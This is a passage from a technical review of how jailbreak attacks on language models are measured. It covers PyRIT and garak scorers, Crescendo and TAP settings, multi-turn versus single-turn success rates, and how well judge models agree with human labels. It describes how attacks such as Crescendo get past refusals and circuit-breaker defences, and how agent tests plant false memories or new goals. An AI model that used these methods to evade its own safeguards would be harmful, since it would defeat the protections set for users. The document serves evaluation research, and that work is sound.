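The first three scorers check only whether the target refused, and count any other reply as a success. They find nearly all the real successes but also pass between 28% and 41% of the failures. The last two check whether the reply meets a stated description. They pass only about 8% of the failures but miss many successes. The first and fourth scorers differ by just two points in accuracy, but on these 395 replies, 48% of which were real successes, the first would give a success rate of 61% and the fourth 38%.

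The scorers in the fourth and fifth rows have the same description in Microsoft's output, including the model and temperature, but one found 134 successes and the other 105. They must differ in something the output omits, most likely the judge's instructions. If a paper named its judge as "PyRIT's true/false scorer with GPT-4o", readers could not tell which of the two it used.

PyRIT labels the objective scorer with the highest F1 so users can select it easily. A scorer with a high F1 on single replies may still be unsuitable for Crescendo, because Crescendo's early questions are meant to get harmless answers. When the tester asks how zoos choose names and the chatbot says that visitors usually vote, the chatbot has neither refused nor revealed anything. Whether a refusal check handles this correctly depends on its instructions, which PyRIT supplies in strict and lenient versions. The lenient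 version counts only explicit refusals and unrelated replies as refusals. If every reply it doesn't count as a refusal is scored as a success, it could report that the name had leaked and end the attack on the first turn.

The strict version treats anything short of directly fulfilling the request as a refusal, so it would correctly show that the name was still secret. But if Crescendo used it to decide when to backtrack, Crescendo would delete the helpful answer about voting. Crescendo therefore needs a lenient refusal check for backtracking and a strict standard for success.

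Even the more cautious true-or-false scorers would be risky in a long attack run. The fourth scorer wrongly passed 17 of 204 failed replies (8.3%). If its errors were independent, it would pass at least one of ten failed replies 58% of the time. The rate in a real attack could be lower or higher, and the labelled examples can't be used to determine which because they are single replies.

Lutz and Westerhoff suggested combining scorers, for example by requiring both that the target did not refuse and that a judge found violent content. By the table's figures, requiring a response to pass both the first and fourth scorers would let through at most 17 of the 204 failures, and possibly far fewer. The pair would find between 126 and 134 of the 191 real successes, missing about a third because the fourth scorer already does. In the same interview, Lutz said that the last thing a tester wants is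 "something like an 80% accurate score", and the most accurate of the ten configurations reaches 83.3%.

Microsoft tests graded scorers by measuring the average difference between their scores and human ones. On violent content, GPT-4o is off by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Azure content filter by 0.24. The filter takes a quarter of the time and gives the same text the same score on every trial. On a category called "exploits", GPT-4o's average error is 0.34. That is more than one step on a five-point scale (0.25), so it could easily move a reply across the threshold. GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders in that category, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.49. Perfect agreement is 1, and Microsoft describes anything below 0.6 as weak.

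A judge with these test results is much more useful than an undocumented one. PyRIT computes an identifier from the scorer's type, instructions, model name, temperature and other settings, and stores the test results under it. When a user runs a scenario with a configuration that Microsoft has tested, PyRIT prints the scorer's error rates beside the attack results. Users can also test their own judges against the same human labels, with three trials per reply by default. However, the identifier stays the same if a company updates a hosted model without renaming it, so PyRIT would then display error rates for the old version.

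### Crescendo and TAP under different settings

By default, PyRIT's Crescendo has the same limits as the paper, ten turns and ten backtracks, although it counts them differently. The paper uses a Judge and a Secondary Judge, but the PyRIT tutorial's output shows only a grade for how fully the reply achieves the task, followed by the threshold, and no assessment from a second judge.

The attacker model can affect the judging as well. In Microsoft's PyRIT code, Crescendo runs the refusal check on the attacker model unless the user supplies another scorer. A tester who tries a stronger attacker model with the default settings also changes the judge that decides when to backtrack, and so can't attribute the whole difference in results to better questions. The Crescendo paper states that it used GPT-4 for both jobs, but a PyRIT user may not notice the default.

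Users and Microsoft's own examples also depart from the standard limits.

| Crescendo in PyRIT | Turns | Backtracks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old orchestrator, default | 10 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Current attack, default | 10 | 10 | apparently 0.8 |
| Microsoft's longer example | 7 | 4 | default |
| Microsoft's short tutorial | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |

Microsoft says it keeps the tutorial short so that it runs quickly, and warns that even the seven-turn example can take a few minutes. The tutorial's settings are not recommendations for research, but people often copy examples. Ozmen and Majumdar also used a small attacker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and their success rate of 69.6% was measured with that combination. "PyRIT Crescendo" is the name of a family of tests, so readers need to know the turns, the backtracks, the threshold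 and all the models to tell which one a paper used.

The short tutorial also illustrates early stopping. Its objective is to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock. The attacker model first asks about the history of lock-picking, then about how modern tools draw on older techniques. The judge gives the second reply the full score of 1.0, which ends the attack, even though the attacker model has not yet asked for instructions and the reply starts as a survey of techniques, tools and their history. A stricter judge might well have let the conversation continue. The tutorial for the simpler Red Teaming attack uses the same model as judge and target, which is convenient for a demonstration but a poor choice for measurement.

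For TAP, the defaults differ more from the paper. PyRIT starts with as many prompts as the width allows and branches only from the second round. With a branching factor of 2, a width of 3 and a depth of 5, the most that it can send in one search is

3 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 27 prompts,

compared with 340 at the paper's settings. On easy targets this may matter little, since Mehrotra and colleagues' searches on GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged about 23 queries. Their searches on Claude 3 Opus averaged 116, however, and PyRIT's defaults would have ended most of the long ones early. A low TAP success rate from PyRIT can therefore mean that the target is robust or simply that the search was short.

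Microsoft also lists TAP as a multi-turn attack, which it defines as one that sends the target more than one turn. In the TAP paper, however, every prompt starts a new conversation. Before comparing a PyRIT result with the published ones, a tester should check the stored conversations to see whether the target had received earlier messages in the same conversation.

The scanner garak keeps the paper's settings as its defaults, so its TAP can send about 13 times as many prompts as PyRIT's. The two tools also have different purposes. garak is built around a library of probes, each a ready-made test for a particular weakness, with matching detectors that check the replies. A user can choose a model and some probes and get a list of failures. With PyRIT, the tester combines an objective, an attack, converters and scorers to suit one product. This takes more skill but makes it easier to test whether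 a particular zoo's chatbot will reveal a particular name. The difference has narrowed, because garak includes adaptive attacks such as PAIR and PyRIT now has prepared scenarios.

### What the stored conversations allow

PyRIT saves its conversations, scores and results in a database, either a local SQLite file or Azure SQL, so a reviewer can audit a reported success by reading the reply behind it. The reviewer can also print the abandoned branches and the exchange with the attacker model. In Crescendo, the abandoned branches include the refusals that backtracking removed from the target's history. If the chatbot had refused four times to name the chick before giving in, the final conversation might contain no refusals, but the database would still have all four.

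DefectDojo's *PyRIT* describes how a security team can import PyRIT results into DefectDojo, a program for managing vulnerabilities. Each result includes the objective, the outcome, the number of turns, the judge's verdict and an identifier that leads back to the full conversation.

PyRIT can also apply a new scorer to replies stored in its database without contacting the target, and can select them by attack, conversation, date or label. A tester could use this to find out how many replies that counted as successes at a threshold of 0.7 would still count at 0.8. PyRIT applies the same objective to every reply it rescores together, so a tester who rescores replies from attacks with different objectives in one batch might ask the judge whether a reply about opening hours reveals the penguin's name.

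Rescoring can correct the count, but it can't continue a search that a false success ended. The database also can't guarantee an identical rerun. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says instead that PyRIT's conversation identifiers and memory replay make exact reproduction possible. That is true of the record, which anyone can reread, and of the messages, which a tester can resend.

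Microsoft warned in its first announcement, however, that the same input to a generative system can produce different outputs. If the zoo's chatbot answers the first question differently, the stored second question may no longer fit, and writing a new one would change the attack. A change to the hosted target, attacker or judge can also alter the result, even if the tester has saved every setting.

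### Testing agents

The Cloud Security Alliance published its assessment in June 2026, jointly with the OWASP AI Exchange, an AI security project. The assessment examined how well PyRIT can test agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools as well as writing text. The Alliance's testers ran PyRIT against GPT-4 in an isolated environment, using scenarios with messages designed to give the model false memories, extra permissions or a new goal.

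The assessment rates PyRIT's coverage at more than 95% for basic automated red-teaming, 80% for testing an agent's written replies and 40% for checking what the agent does. The percentages appear to be estimates, since the accompanying table marks all five basic functions as fully supported. The table, which is more informative, lists role escalation, false memories and manipulated goals as supported; tool misuse and long-term changes in behaviour as partly supported; and tracking an agent's internal state and testing several agents together as unsupported.

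Most of these gaps exist because PyRIT judges what the target writes. Suppose the zoo's chatbot can also issue tickets, and a tester tries to get a free one. If the chatbot replies that it has issued the ticket, a scorer will probably report a success, even if the ticketing system rejected the request. The opposite error is possible if the chatbot issues the ticket and then writes that it can't. Even a judge that never misread the text would be wrong in both cases. To avoid these errors, the tester would have to connect PyRIT to the ticketing system's records, for example through a custom scorer, and the Alliance notes that such connections require extra engineering.

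Parts of the assessment seem to describe an older version of PyRIT. It uses the "orchestrator" names throughout and says PyRIT stores its logs in DuckDB, which the current home page doesn't mention. It also says PyRIT has built-in connections only to Azure, OpenAI and generic web endpoints, but the home page also lists Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face. The complaint that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns may also be partly out of date, since Microsoft has added scenarios. The gap in observing actions is more likely to remain, because the scorers in the current documentation still mainly assess message content.

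The Alliance also found PyRIT difficult for beginners. Many well-known models refuse to write attack messages, and the quality of attacks and verdicts depends on the models used, so testers have to spend time finding suitable ones. The Alliance recommends that an experienced person choose the strategy and interpret the results.

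## Whether the conversation itself adds anything, 2024 to 2026

Many researchers argue that single-turn tests miss weaknesses that only appear in conversation, usually on the evidence that multi-turn attacks succeed more often. Part of that difference may come from the number of tries, because an attacker with ten turns has ten chances to get a forbidden reply instead of one.

*AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated multi-turn attack, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and credits the improvement to gradual steering. Suppose that the tester had instead sent five unconnected prompts, each with an independent 35% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

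1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ = 88%.

Five separate prompts might therefore have done as well as the conversation. They might also have done much worse, because some objectives are harder than others. If single prompts always work on 35% of the objectives and never on the rest, four more tries add nothing. The expected rate after five tries is between 35% and 88%, depending on how much difficulty varies across objectives. Only a test with five separate prompts could show how much of the 86% came from the conversation.

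### What has to be equal

A fair comparison between a multi-turn conversation and a set of separate prompts gives both attacks the same objectives and the same number of messages to the target, including any that backtracking later deletes. The same judge should score both by the same rule, so if any reply in the conversation can count as a success, any reply to the separate prompts should count too. Ideally, the same attacker model writes the messages for both attacks and can read the target's earlier replies in each.

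Suppose a newspaper's chatbot must not reveal the answers to today's crossword. One tester opens ten new chats and asks for 7 across in ten different ways, learning from each refusal. A second tester sends ten messages in one chat, starting with a question about how cryptic clues work. If the second tester gets more answers over many crosswords, the conversation has probably helped.

### Human testers against automated prompts

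*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that the conversation itself adds something. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI, asked experienced human testers to attack four defended versions of the same small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 240 objectives from HarmBench.

The first tester had 30 minutes per objective in an ordinary chat window. If the result was only partly successful, a second tester started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third did. Testers could send any number of messages. GPT-4o then checked the approved jailbreaks and could reject them but not add any. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks, including PAIR and the suffix search by Zou and colleagues.

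One of the defences, the circuit-breaker training mentioned earlier, fine-tunes a model until its internal activations on harmful examples are unrelated to those of the original model. The model then breaks off a harmful answer and often writes gibberish instead. The training also keeps the activations on harmless text close to what they were.

| Defence | Human testers | At least one of six automated attacks | PAIR alone |
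|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT (adversarial training on internal activations) | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA (trains refusal later in an answer) | 87.9% | 68.3% | 29.6% |
| Cygnet (a closed system that also uses circuit breaking) | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates are shares of objectives. Cygnet's automated results come from its developers' paper, and Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human result. On the other three defences, the human testers' rates are 20 to 65 percentage points higher than those of the combined automated attacks.

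The objectives were the same for these three defences, and the judging was, if anything, stricter for the human testers. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks against these defences that human reviewers had approved. But the number of tries differed. The released conversations average 5.4 prompts (2,912 prompts in 537 conversations), but this excludes everything the testers tried and abandoned. Three people could spend up to 90 minutes on one objective.

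Nearly 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations had more than one turn. The earlier turns may not have been necessary, since a tester who fails three times and succeeds on the fourth message also produces a four-turn conversation. Some testers reported that plain, direct requests worked well on Cygnet. To separate the effect of the testers' skill from the effect of the conversation, the researchers would have had to limit some testers to one message per chat, which they suggest for future work.

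Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, but the results do show that a defence can score well against these six attacks and still fail against skilled people. The study included no automated multi-turn attack because Crescendo's code had not yet been released.

### Crescendo against circuit breakers

The 54.2% success rate reported earlier for Crescendo against circuit breakers comes from a later experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who planned 20 runs for each of ten objectives. The average for single-turn attacks was 3.8%.

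These two figures can't be compared fairly, because the objectives and judges differed and Crescendo could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks in each run. The counting rules probably differed too, since 54.2% is a share of runs. Crescendo's success rate would be 100% if counted by objective, because at least one run succeeded on each of the ten objectives. PAIR's 5.4% in the Scale AI study is a second low single-turn result against this defence, but comparing it with Crescendo's result raises most of the same problems.

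A better comparison in the same experiment is between the defended model and the original Llama-3-8B. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of runs on the original, only ten percentage points more than on the defended version. The objectives, limits and judge were the same for both models, so extra tries can't explain why the defence made so little difference.

With 20 runs per objective, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not. The published rates fit 83 successes in 153 runs on the defended model and 111 in 173 on the original, so 47 and 27 runs appear to be missing. If all the missing runs failed, the rates would be 41.5% and 55.5%.

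The judge's mistakes, described earlier, add further uncertainty, although Bullwinkel and colleagues had given it a written list of criteria for each objective.

They also recorded the model's activations on the final, harmful reply in each of the five conversations they had carried out by hand. When the context included the whole conversation, the activations mostly fell in the region that the model uses for harmless text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request but kept the same reply, the activations moved towards the harmful region. The number of tries can't explain this shift, because the reply was identical in both cases. The shift suggests that the earlier text changes how the model processes a harmful reply, and that circuit breakers trained on single exchanges may not react to it.

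### The same text in one message

A conversation could help an attack because of the text it gives the target, or because that text arrives over several turns. The attack generally still worked in the single-message test described earlier, which supports the first explanation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also blocked the model's access to its own earlier replies while leaving the user's questions visible. In some conversations their classifier then rated the final reply as more harmful, but in others little changed. The model's own replies therefore seem to matter in some attacks, while others depend mostly on the user's questions.

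In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which each jailbreak exists both as a single prompt and as a conversation with equivalent content. The two forms had different success rates, and a defence against one did not guarantee protection against the other. Filters based on language models also reacted differently to the two forms.

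The two results may be compatible. The single message in the Crescendo test contained all of the target's replies, but a prompt written in advance can't contain replies a new target hasn't given yet. If those replies matter, the two versions in the dataset would differ in content as well as format.

*M2S* (2025) converts human testers' conversations into single prompts, which are cheaper to run at scale. A successful prompt shows that the target can fail without a conversation, but its query count leaves out the attempts made in the original conversation.

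### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks side by side

He, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Not All Turns Matter*, running both kinds of attack on the same objectives and judging the results with the same classifier. Each multi-turn attempt could last up to five turns. The table gives the success rates for one attempt at each of 159 HarmBench objectives and omits multi-turn attackers that need special training.

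| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | single-turn | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | single-turn | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | single-turn | 45.9% | 34.0% | 2.5% |
| Crescendo | multi-turn | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| MUSE-A | multi-turn | 51.6% | 18.2% | 6.9% |
| ActorAttack | multi-turn | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | multi-turn | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |

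AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack, is the most successful attack in the table on both Qwen and Llama. On Llama, PAIR also beats three of the four multi-turn attacks. The results on these two models alone give little reason to think that conversation helps.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gives the opposite result. Each single-turn attack succeeds on less than 4% of the objectives, while ActorAttack and X-Teaming each succeed on more than a third. MUSE-A's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo, 11 successes to six, could be chance, but ActorAttack has 65 successes. The benefit of conversation may therefore depend on the target and be greatest when the target reliably refuses single prompts.

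The comparison still does not hold query budgets or attacker models constant. He et al. describe the other methods' query budgets as comparable to or much larger than their own attack's. X-Teaming used GPT-4o as its attacker, and a strong attacker may write better prompts in any format.

Against gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model used as an untrained attacker, succeeded on 22.6% of the same objectives in conversations of up to five turns. PAIR succeeded on 3.1%, although its usual settings allow 60 queries. If PAIR ran at roughly those settings, neither a strong attacker model nor a large number of tries seems to explain the difference. Against Llama, the same small attacker succeeded on only 23.1%, well below PAIR.

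Conversation can also put the attacker at a disadvantage. Attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely recovered once the target had refused in the first two turns, though attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could. A refusal in the history may make another refusal more likely, and single-turn attacks avoid this problem by starting a new chat each time.

In *MultiBreak*, Song and colleagues also compared conversations with single prompts on the same harmful intents, allowing one attempt each, and found that conversations succeeded more often. But specially trained attacker models wrote the conversations, while a separate method, ADV-LLM, supplied the single prompts. The difference could therefore reflect how the attacks were produced as well as their format.

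### How budgets and judges change multi-turn scores

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the search budget and the judge affect the published success rates of five multi-turn attacks. They first ran each attack with its original settings and judge, allowing up to 50 messages. They then limited every attack to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table shows the results on GPT-5, a 2025 model. ActorBreaker is another name for ActorAttack.

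| Attack | Original settings and judge | Ten messages | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo has the lowest success rate of the five with the original settings and the second highest with both restrictions, because its rate falls by less than six points while three of the others fall further. Foot-In-The-Door drops from 71.1% to 7.6%, mostly because the other judges reject what its own judge accepted. Across the four targets in the study, the smaller budget lowers success rates by up to 36 points and the agreement rule lowers them by up to 69.

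Differences of this size could easily make conversation look more or less effective than it is. If a paper compared Foot-In-The-Door's 71.1% with a single-turn attack scored by a stricter judge, most of the gap might come from the difference in judges. Zhang and colleagues did not include a single-turn attack, so their study can't show how much of the remaining success depends on conversation.

The study offers some evidence that reading the target's replies helps. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under both restrictions, write each message after seeing the reply to the last one. The other three plan their messages in advance. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages with those of other attacks substantially lowered its success rate. But PAIR and Tree of Attacks also read earlier replies, so the evidence supports the value of adapting to replies more directly than the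 value of conversation.

### How many of the turns an attack needs

If the earlier turns of a conversation contribute to an attack, removing them should make it fail. The test of Crescendo on Llama-2 showed such an effect in one conversation, and two studies from 2026 tested for it in larger samples.

He and colleagues removed one turn at a time, together with the target's reply, from successful conversations. They kept the final message and asked the target to answer it again. The attack then failed in 47.1% of cases.

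The 47.1% probably overstates how often the missing turn was essential. A target that samples its words at random may refuse the second time even if nothing has changed, and the attack stopped at its first success, which may have been luck. Measuring this effect would require also resampling the last reply with the full conversation in place. The figure can also miss needed context, because if two turns supply the same context, removing either one has no effect, and both look unnecessary although the attack needs one of them.

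Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed turns only from the beginning. They sent the last few attacker messages in a new chat and let the target write new replies. If vⱼ is the judge's score at turn j of the original conversation, and v(k) is the score when only the last k messages up to that turn are used, the "effective horizon" is

H = the smallest k for which v(k) ≥ vⱼ − ε,

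where ε is a small tolerance. Dividing H by j gives the share of messages needed. In successful five-turn X-Teaming conversations, the average share was 0.51, or about 2.6 of the five messages.

For two-turn conversations, the average share was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail, a trained attacker. Because the share can only be 0.5 or 1 in a two-turn conversation, the last message alone was enough in about 54% of cases with X-Teaming and 64% with TROJail. In those cases, the attack did not need the first turn to affect the target. Wei and colleagues point out that the first turn may still have helped the attacker model work out what to ask next.

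The five-turn result could reflect chance rather than a real role for conversation. If the five messages were merely separate tries, and a message that worked once always worked again, the last message would work by itself and the share would be 0.2. But if each replay had a 20% chance of success, however many messages it contained, the shortest successful replay would contain 2.6 messages on average among conversations that had one, the same as the published figure. About a third of the conversations would have no successful replay (0.8⁵ = 33%), so counting those conversations would help to distinguish the two explanations. Repeating each replay several times, which the researchers suggest as an improvement, would help even more.

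### Results on models from 2026

In the same study, Wei and colleagues also ran two multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, against recent models on 159 HarmBench objectives, with Qwen2.5-32B as the attacker and GPT-4o as the judge. Only the top score on a five-point scale counted as a success. Attacks that failed after five turns got five more, with either the full conversation or a shortened history. To shorten the history, they went back to the highest-scoring turn and kept only the messages needed to reach that score again. The table shows the results for X-Teaming.

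| Target | After five turns | Five more, whole conversation | Five more, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 25.8% |

ActorBreaker had lower rates on all four targets after the first five turns, from 8.2% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 26.4% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the targets was an Anthropic model. GPT-4o is much older than them, and its verdicts have the same weaknesses here as in the earlier studies.

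Shortening the conversation history helped both attacks on every target, which suggests that a long build-up wasn't what made them work. The longer history may have contained refusals or failed approaches that made the target more cautious. Going back to the best turn but keeping all the history before it helped less, so the failures after that turn weren't the only problem.

The two versions did not use the same number of queries, however. Finding the shortest history requires replays, which can add up to ten messages if the best turn was the fifth (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). Wei and colleagues say the method is not meant to save queries. Some of its advantage may therefore come from more tries, a problem that also affects comparisons with single prompts. The experiment had no single-turn attack with an equal budget, so it measures how often these conversations succeed on current models but not how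 much the conversation contributes.

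## Judges checked against human labels, 2024 to 2026

The tests on 2026 models used GPT-4o to judge which attacks had succeeded. A tester can check such a judge after the search by asking people to label the same stored replies. This measures how often the judge is wrong, but it can't recover jailbreaks that the search missed.

### Attempts at a common judge

In early 2024, papers on automated attacks scored their results in so many ways that readers could rarely compare them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine set-ups. They also found that success rates based on phrase matching could change by up to 30% depending on how long a reply the tester allowed, probably because a longer reply is more likely to contain a phrase from the refusal list. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments).

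HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' collection of 510 forbidden behaviours, comes with its own judge. A reply counts as a success if the target carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to. A program with mistakes can still count, because the researchers wanted to measure the target's safety training separately from its skill. For copyright behaviours, a separate classifier instead checks whether the reply contains the protected text.

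The judge for the other behaviours is Llama 2 13B, an open model that the researchers fine-tuned for this task. It was more accurate than the existing judges on replies they had labelled by hand. They also tested several judges on three kinds of difficult reply: a refusal followed by the forbidden content, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text on an unrelated subject. Many of the older judges couldn't judge these reliably. Another advantage of an open judge is that its owner can't change it without notice, as the owner of a hosted model can.

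*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher standard for success by excluding "empty" jailbreaks, in which the target doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, most replies were vacuous or incoherent.

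Their judge reads the objective and the reply, writes out its reasoning, and then decides whether the target refused (1 for yes, 0 for no). It also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 4 out of 5 for being specific and 2 out of 5 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal always scores 0. In the paper, GPT-4o-mini applies this rubric. Souly and colleagues also trained a small open model, Gemma 2B, on about 15,000 replies that the rubric version had scored, so the small model probably learned some of the larger one's mistakes.

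Five hired raters scored 1,361 replies, and the median rating for each reply was used to check the judges' scores. The replies came from 17 jailbreaks and four target models, including Dolphin, whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin was included because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three. The numbers below are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a positive bias means that a judge scores replies too high on average.

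| Judge | Bias | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies that people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| PAIR's judging instructions | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |
| StrongREJECT, small model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 |

The new judges do less well in the last column. The rubric's average error was 0.039 on replies that the labellers scored zero, 0.196 on the rest and 0.077 overall, so the labellers must have given about three quarters of the replies a zero. On the remaining quarter, the rubric was off by an average of almost one 0.25 step on the five-point scale, and PAIR's instructions, which Tree of Attacks also uses, were nearly as accurate. Most of StrongREJECT's advantage therefore comes from recognising worthless replies,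 which is still valuable because most attempts in an attack produce them.

Souly and colleagues also investigated why empty jailbreaks are so common. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, which answers harmful questions anyway, so any fall in the score had to come from worse answers. They also applied the same jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at avoiding refusals tended to produce the worst answers. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore tend to overrate these jailbreaks. PAIR was one of the few jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues considered highly effective.

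*JailbreakBench* puts more emphasis on keeping results available for later checks. It accepts any kind of attack or defence, applies the same metrics to all of them, and archives the jailbreaks, which lets later researchers send the prompts again and score the replies with a better judge. Its comparison with human labels, mentioned earlier, was an early warning about phrase matching.

### Errors and differences of definition

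A judge may disagree with a human label because it misread the reply or because the labeller defined success differently. For example, *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a success only if it shows an understanding of the request and answers it completely, clearly and on topic, which is a much stricter standard than HarmBench's.

Suppose a cinema tells its chatbot not to give away the ending of a mystery film. The attacker's objective is to find out who stole a painting and where the thief hid it. The table applies the three published definitions to invented replies.

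| Reply | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailMeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Of course! What a twist that was!" | failure | close to 0 | failure |
| Names the thief but not the hiding place | probably a success | middling score | failure |
| Confidently gives the wrong thief and the wrong place | success | possibly a high score | probably a success |
| "I can't discuss endings", then the whole ending | success | 0 if the judge marks it as a refusal, otherwise high | success |

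Counting the first reply as a success is a mistake by any of these definitions. HarmBench and JailMeter can give opposite verdicts on the second reply and both be right. A more accurate judge wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the tester has to decide whether half the ending is enough to count as a success.

The wrong ending is harder to classify. Souly and colleagues chose objectives with answers that people could look up, which helps labellers spot false information. But under the rubric, the judge rates whether the reply is convincing, and a judge with no information about the film may well rate the wrong ending as convincing. A score of 0 for the last reply would be an error, since the chatbot gave the whole ending after apologising.

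Writing the tester's preferred definition into the judge's instructions may not prevent such disagreements. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, some general language models and some built for safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they already treated as safe. A judge might therefore treat revealing the end of a film as harmless and report a failed attack, even if the cinema's rules forbid it.

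### Judges on unfamiliar replies

Even with an agreed definition, a judge can do worse when the replies look different. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as a different writing style, could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the judge misses 10% of the successes but never counts a failure as a success. The measured success rate would be 45%. If another target's style raised the share of missed successes to 34%, the measured rate would be 33%, and that target would look safer only because of its style.

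In red-teaming, the attack, the target and the objectives may all be new to the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) ran five attacks, including PAIR and the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, on four open models with 100 HarmBench objectives. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Replies rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. As in HarmBench, a reply could count as harmful even if its information was wrong.

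The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 of these replies, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. With direct requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly labelled about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

Adjusting the threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge, another of the four, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A judge that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

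These replies were unusually difficult to judge, however. Some of the attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per objective, far too many for people to read, so the labellers saw only replies that StrongREJECT's small model had already classed as harmful. This removed nearly all the obvious failures. For example, if 1,000 attempts produce 900 plain refusals and 100 doubtful replies, 50 of which are real successes, a judge that classes every refusal correctly but counts every doubtful reply as a success is right on 95% of all replies but only 50% of the doubtful ones. Its verdicts would give a success rate of 10%, when the true rate is 5%.

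A judge can therefore have high accuracy in an ordinary test and near-chance accuracy in this one. The test also can't measure how many successes a judge would miss among all the replies, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had rejected.

PAIR's attacker model receives the judge's score in every round, so PAIR is not a clean control for attacks that exploit a judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues nevertheless treat it as an attack that works without feedback from a judge.

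Schwinn and colleagues also found that agreement among the judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. On some objectives, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, whereas it would have stayed close to its usual level if the judges made independent mistakes. A panel of judges may therefore remove fewer false successes than its size suggests, though Franco's panel, with models from five companies, may have had more varied weaknesses than these four judges.

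Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several judged successes for each objective instead of stopping at the first. At 20% precision, the chance that at least one is real rises from 20% with one judged success to 67% with five and 89% with ten. These figures assume independent errors, so the true chances are probably lower where judges consistently misread an objective.

The paper also proposes keeping only objectives that judges handle well. Using the best 41 of the 100 raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper reports as both 57% and 53%. This makes the count more reliable but leaves out harms that are difficult to judge.

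### Where StrongREJECT missed three quarters of the successes

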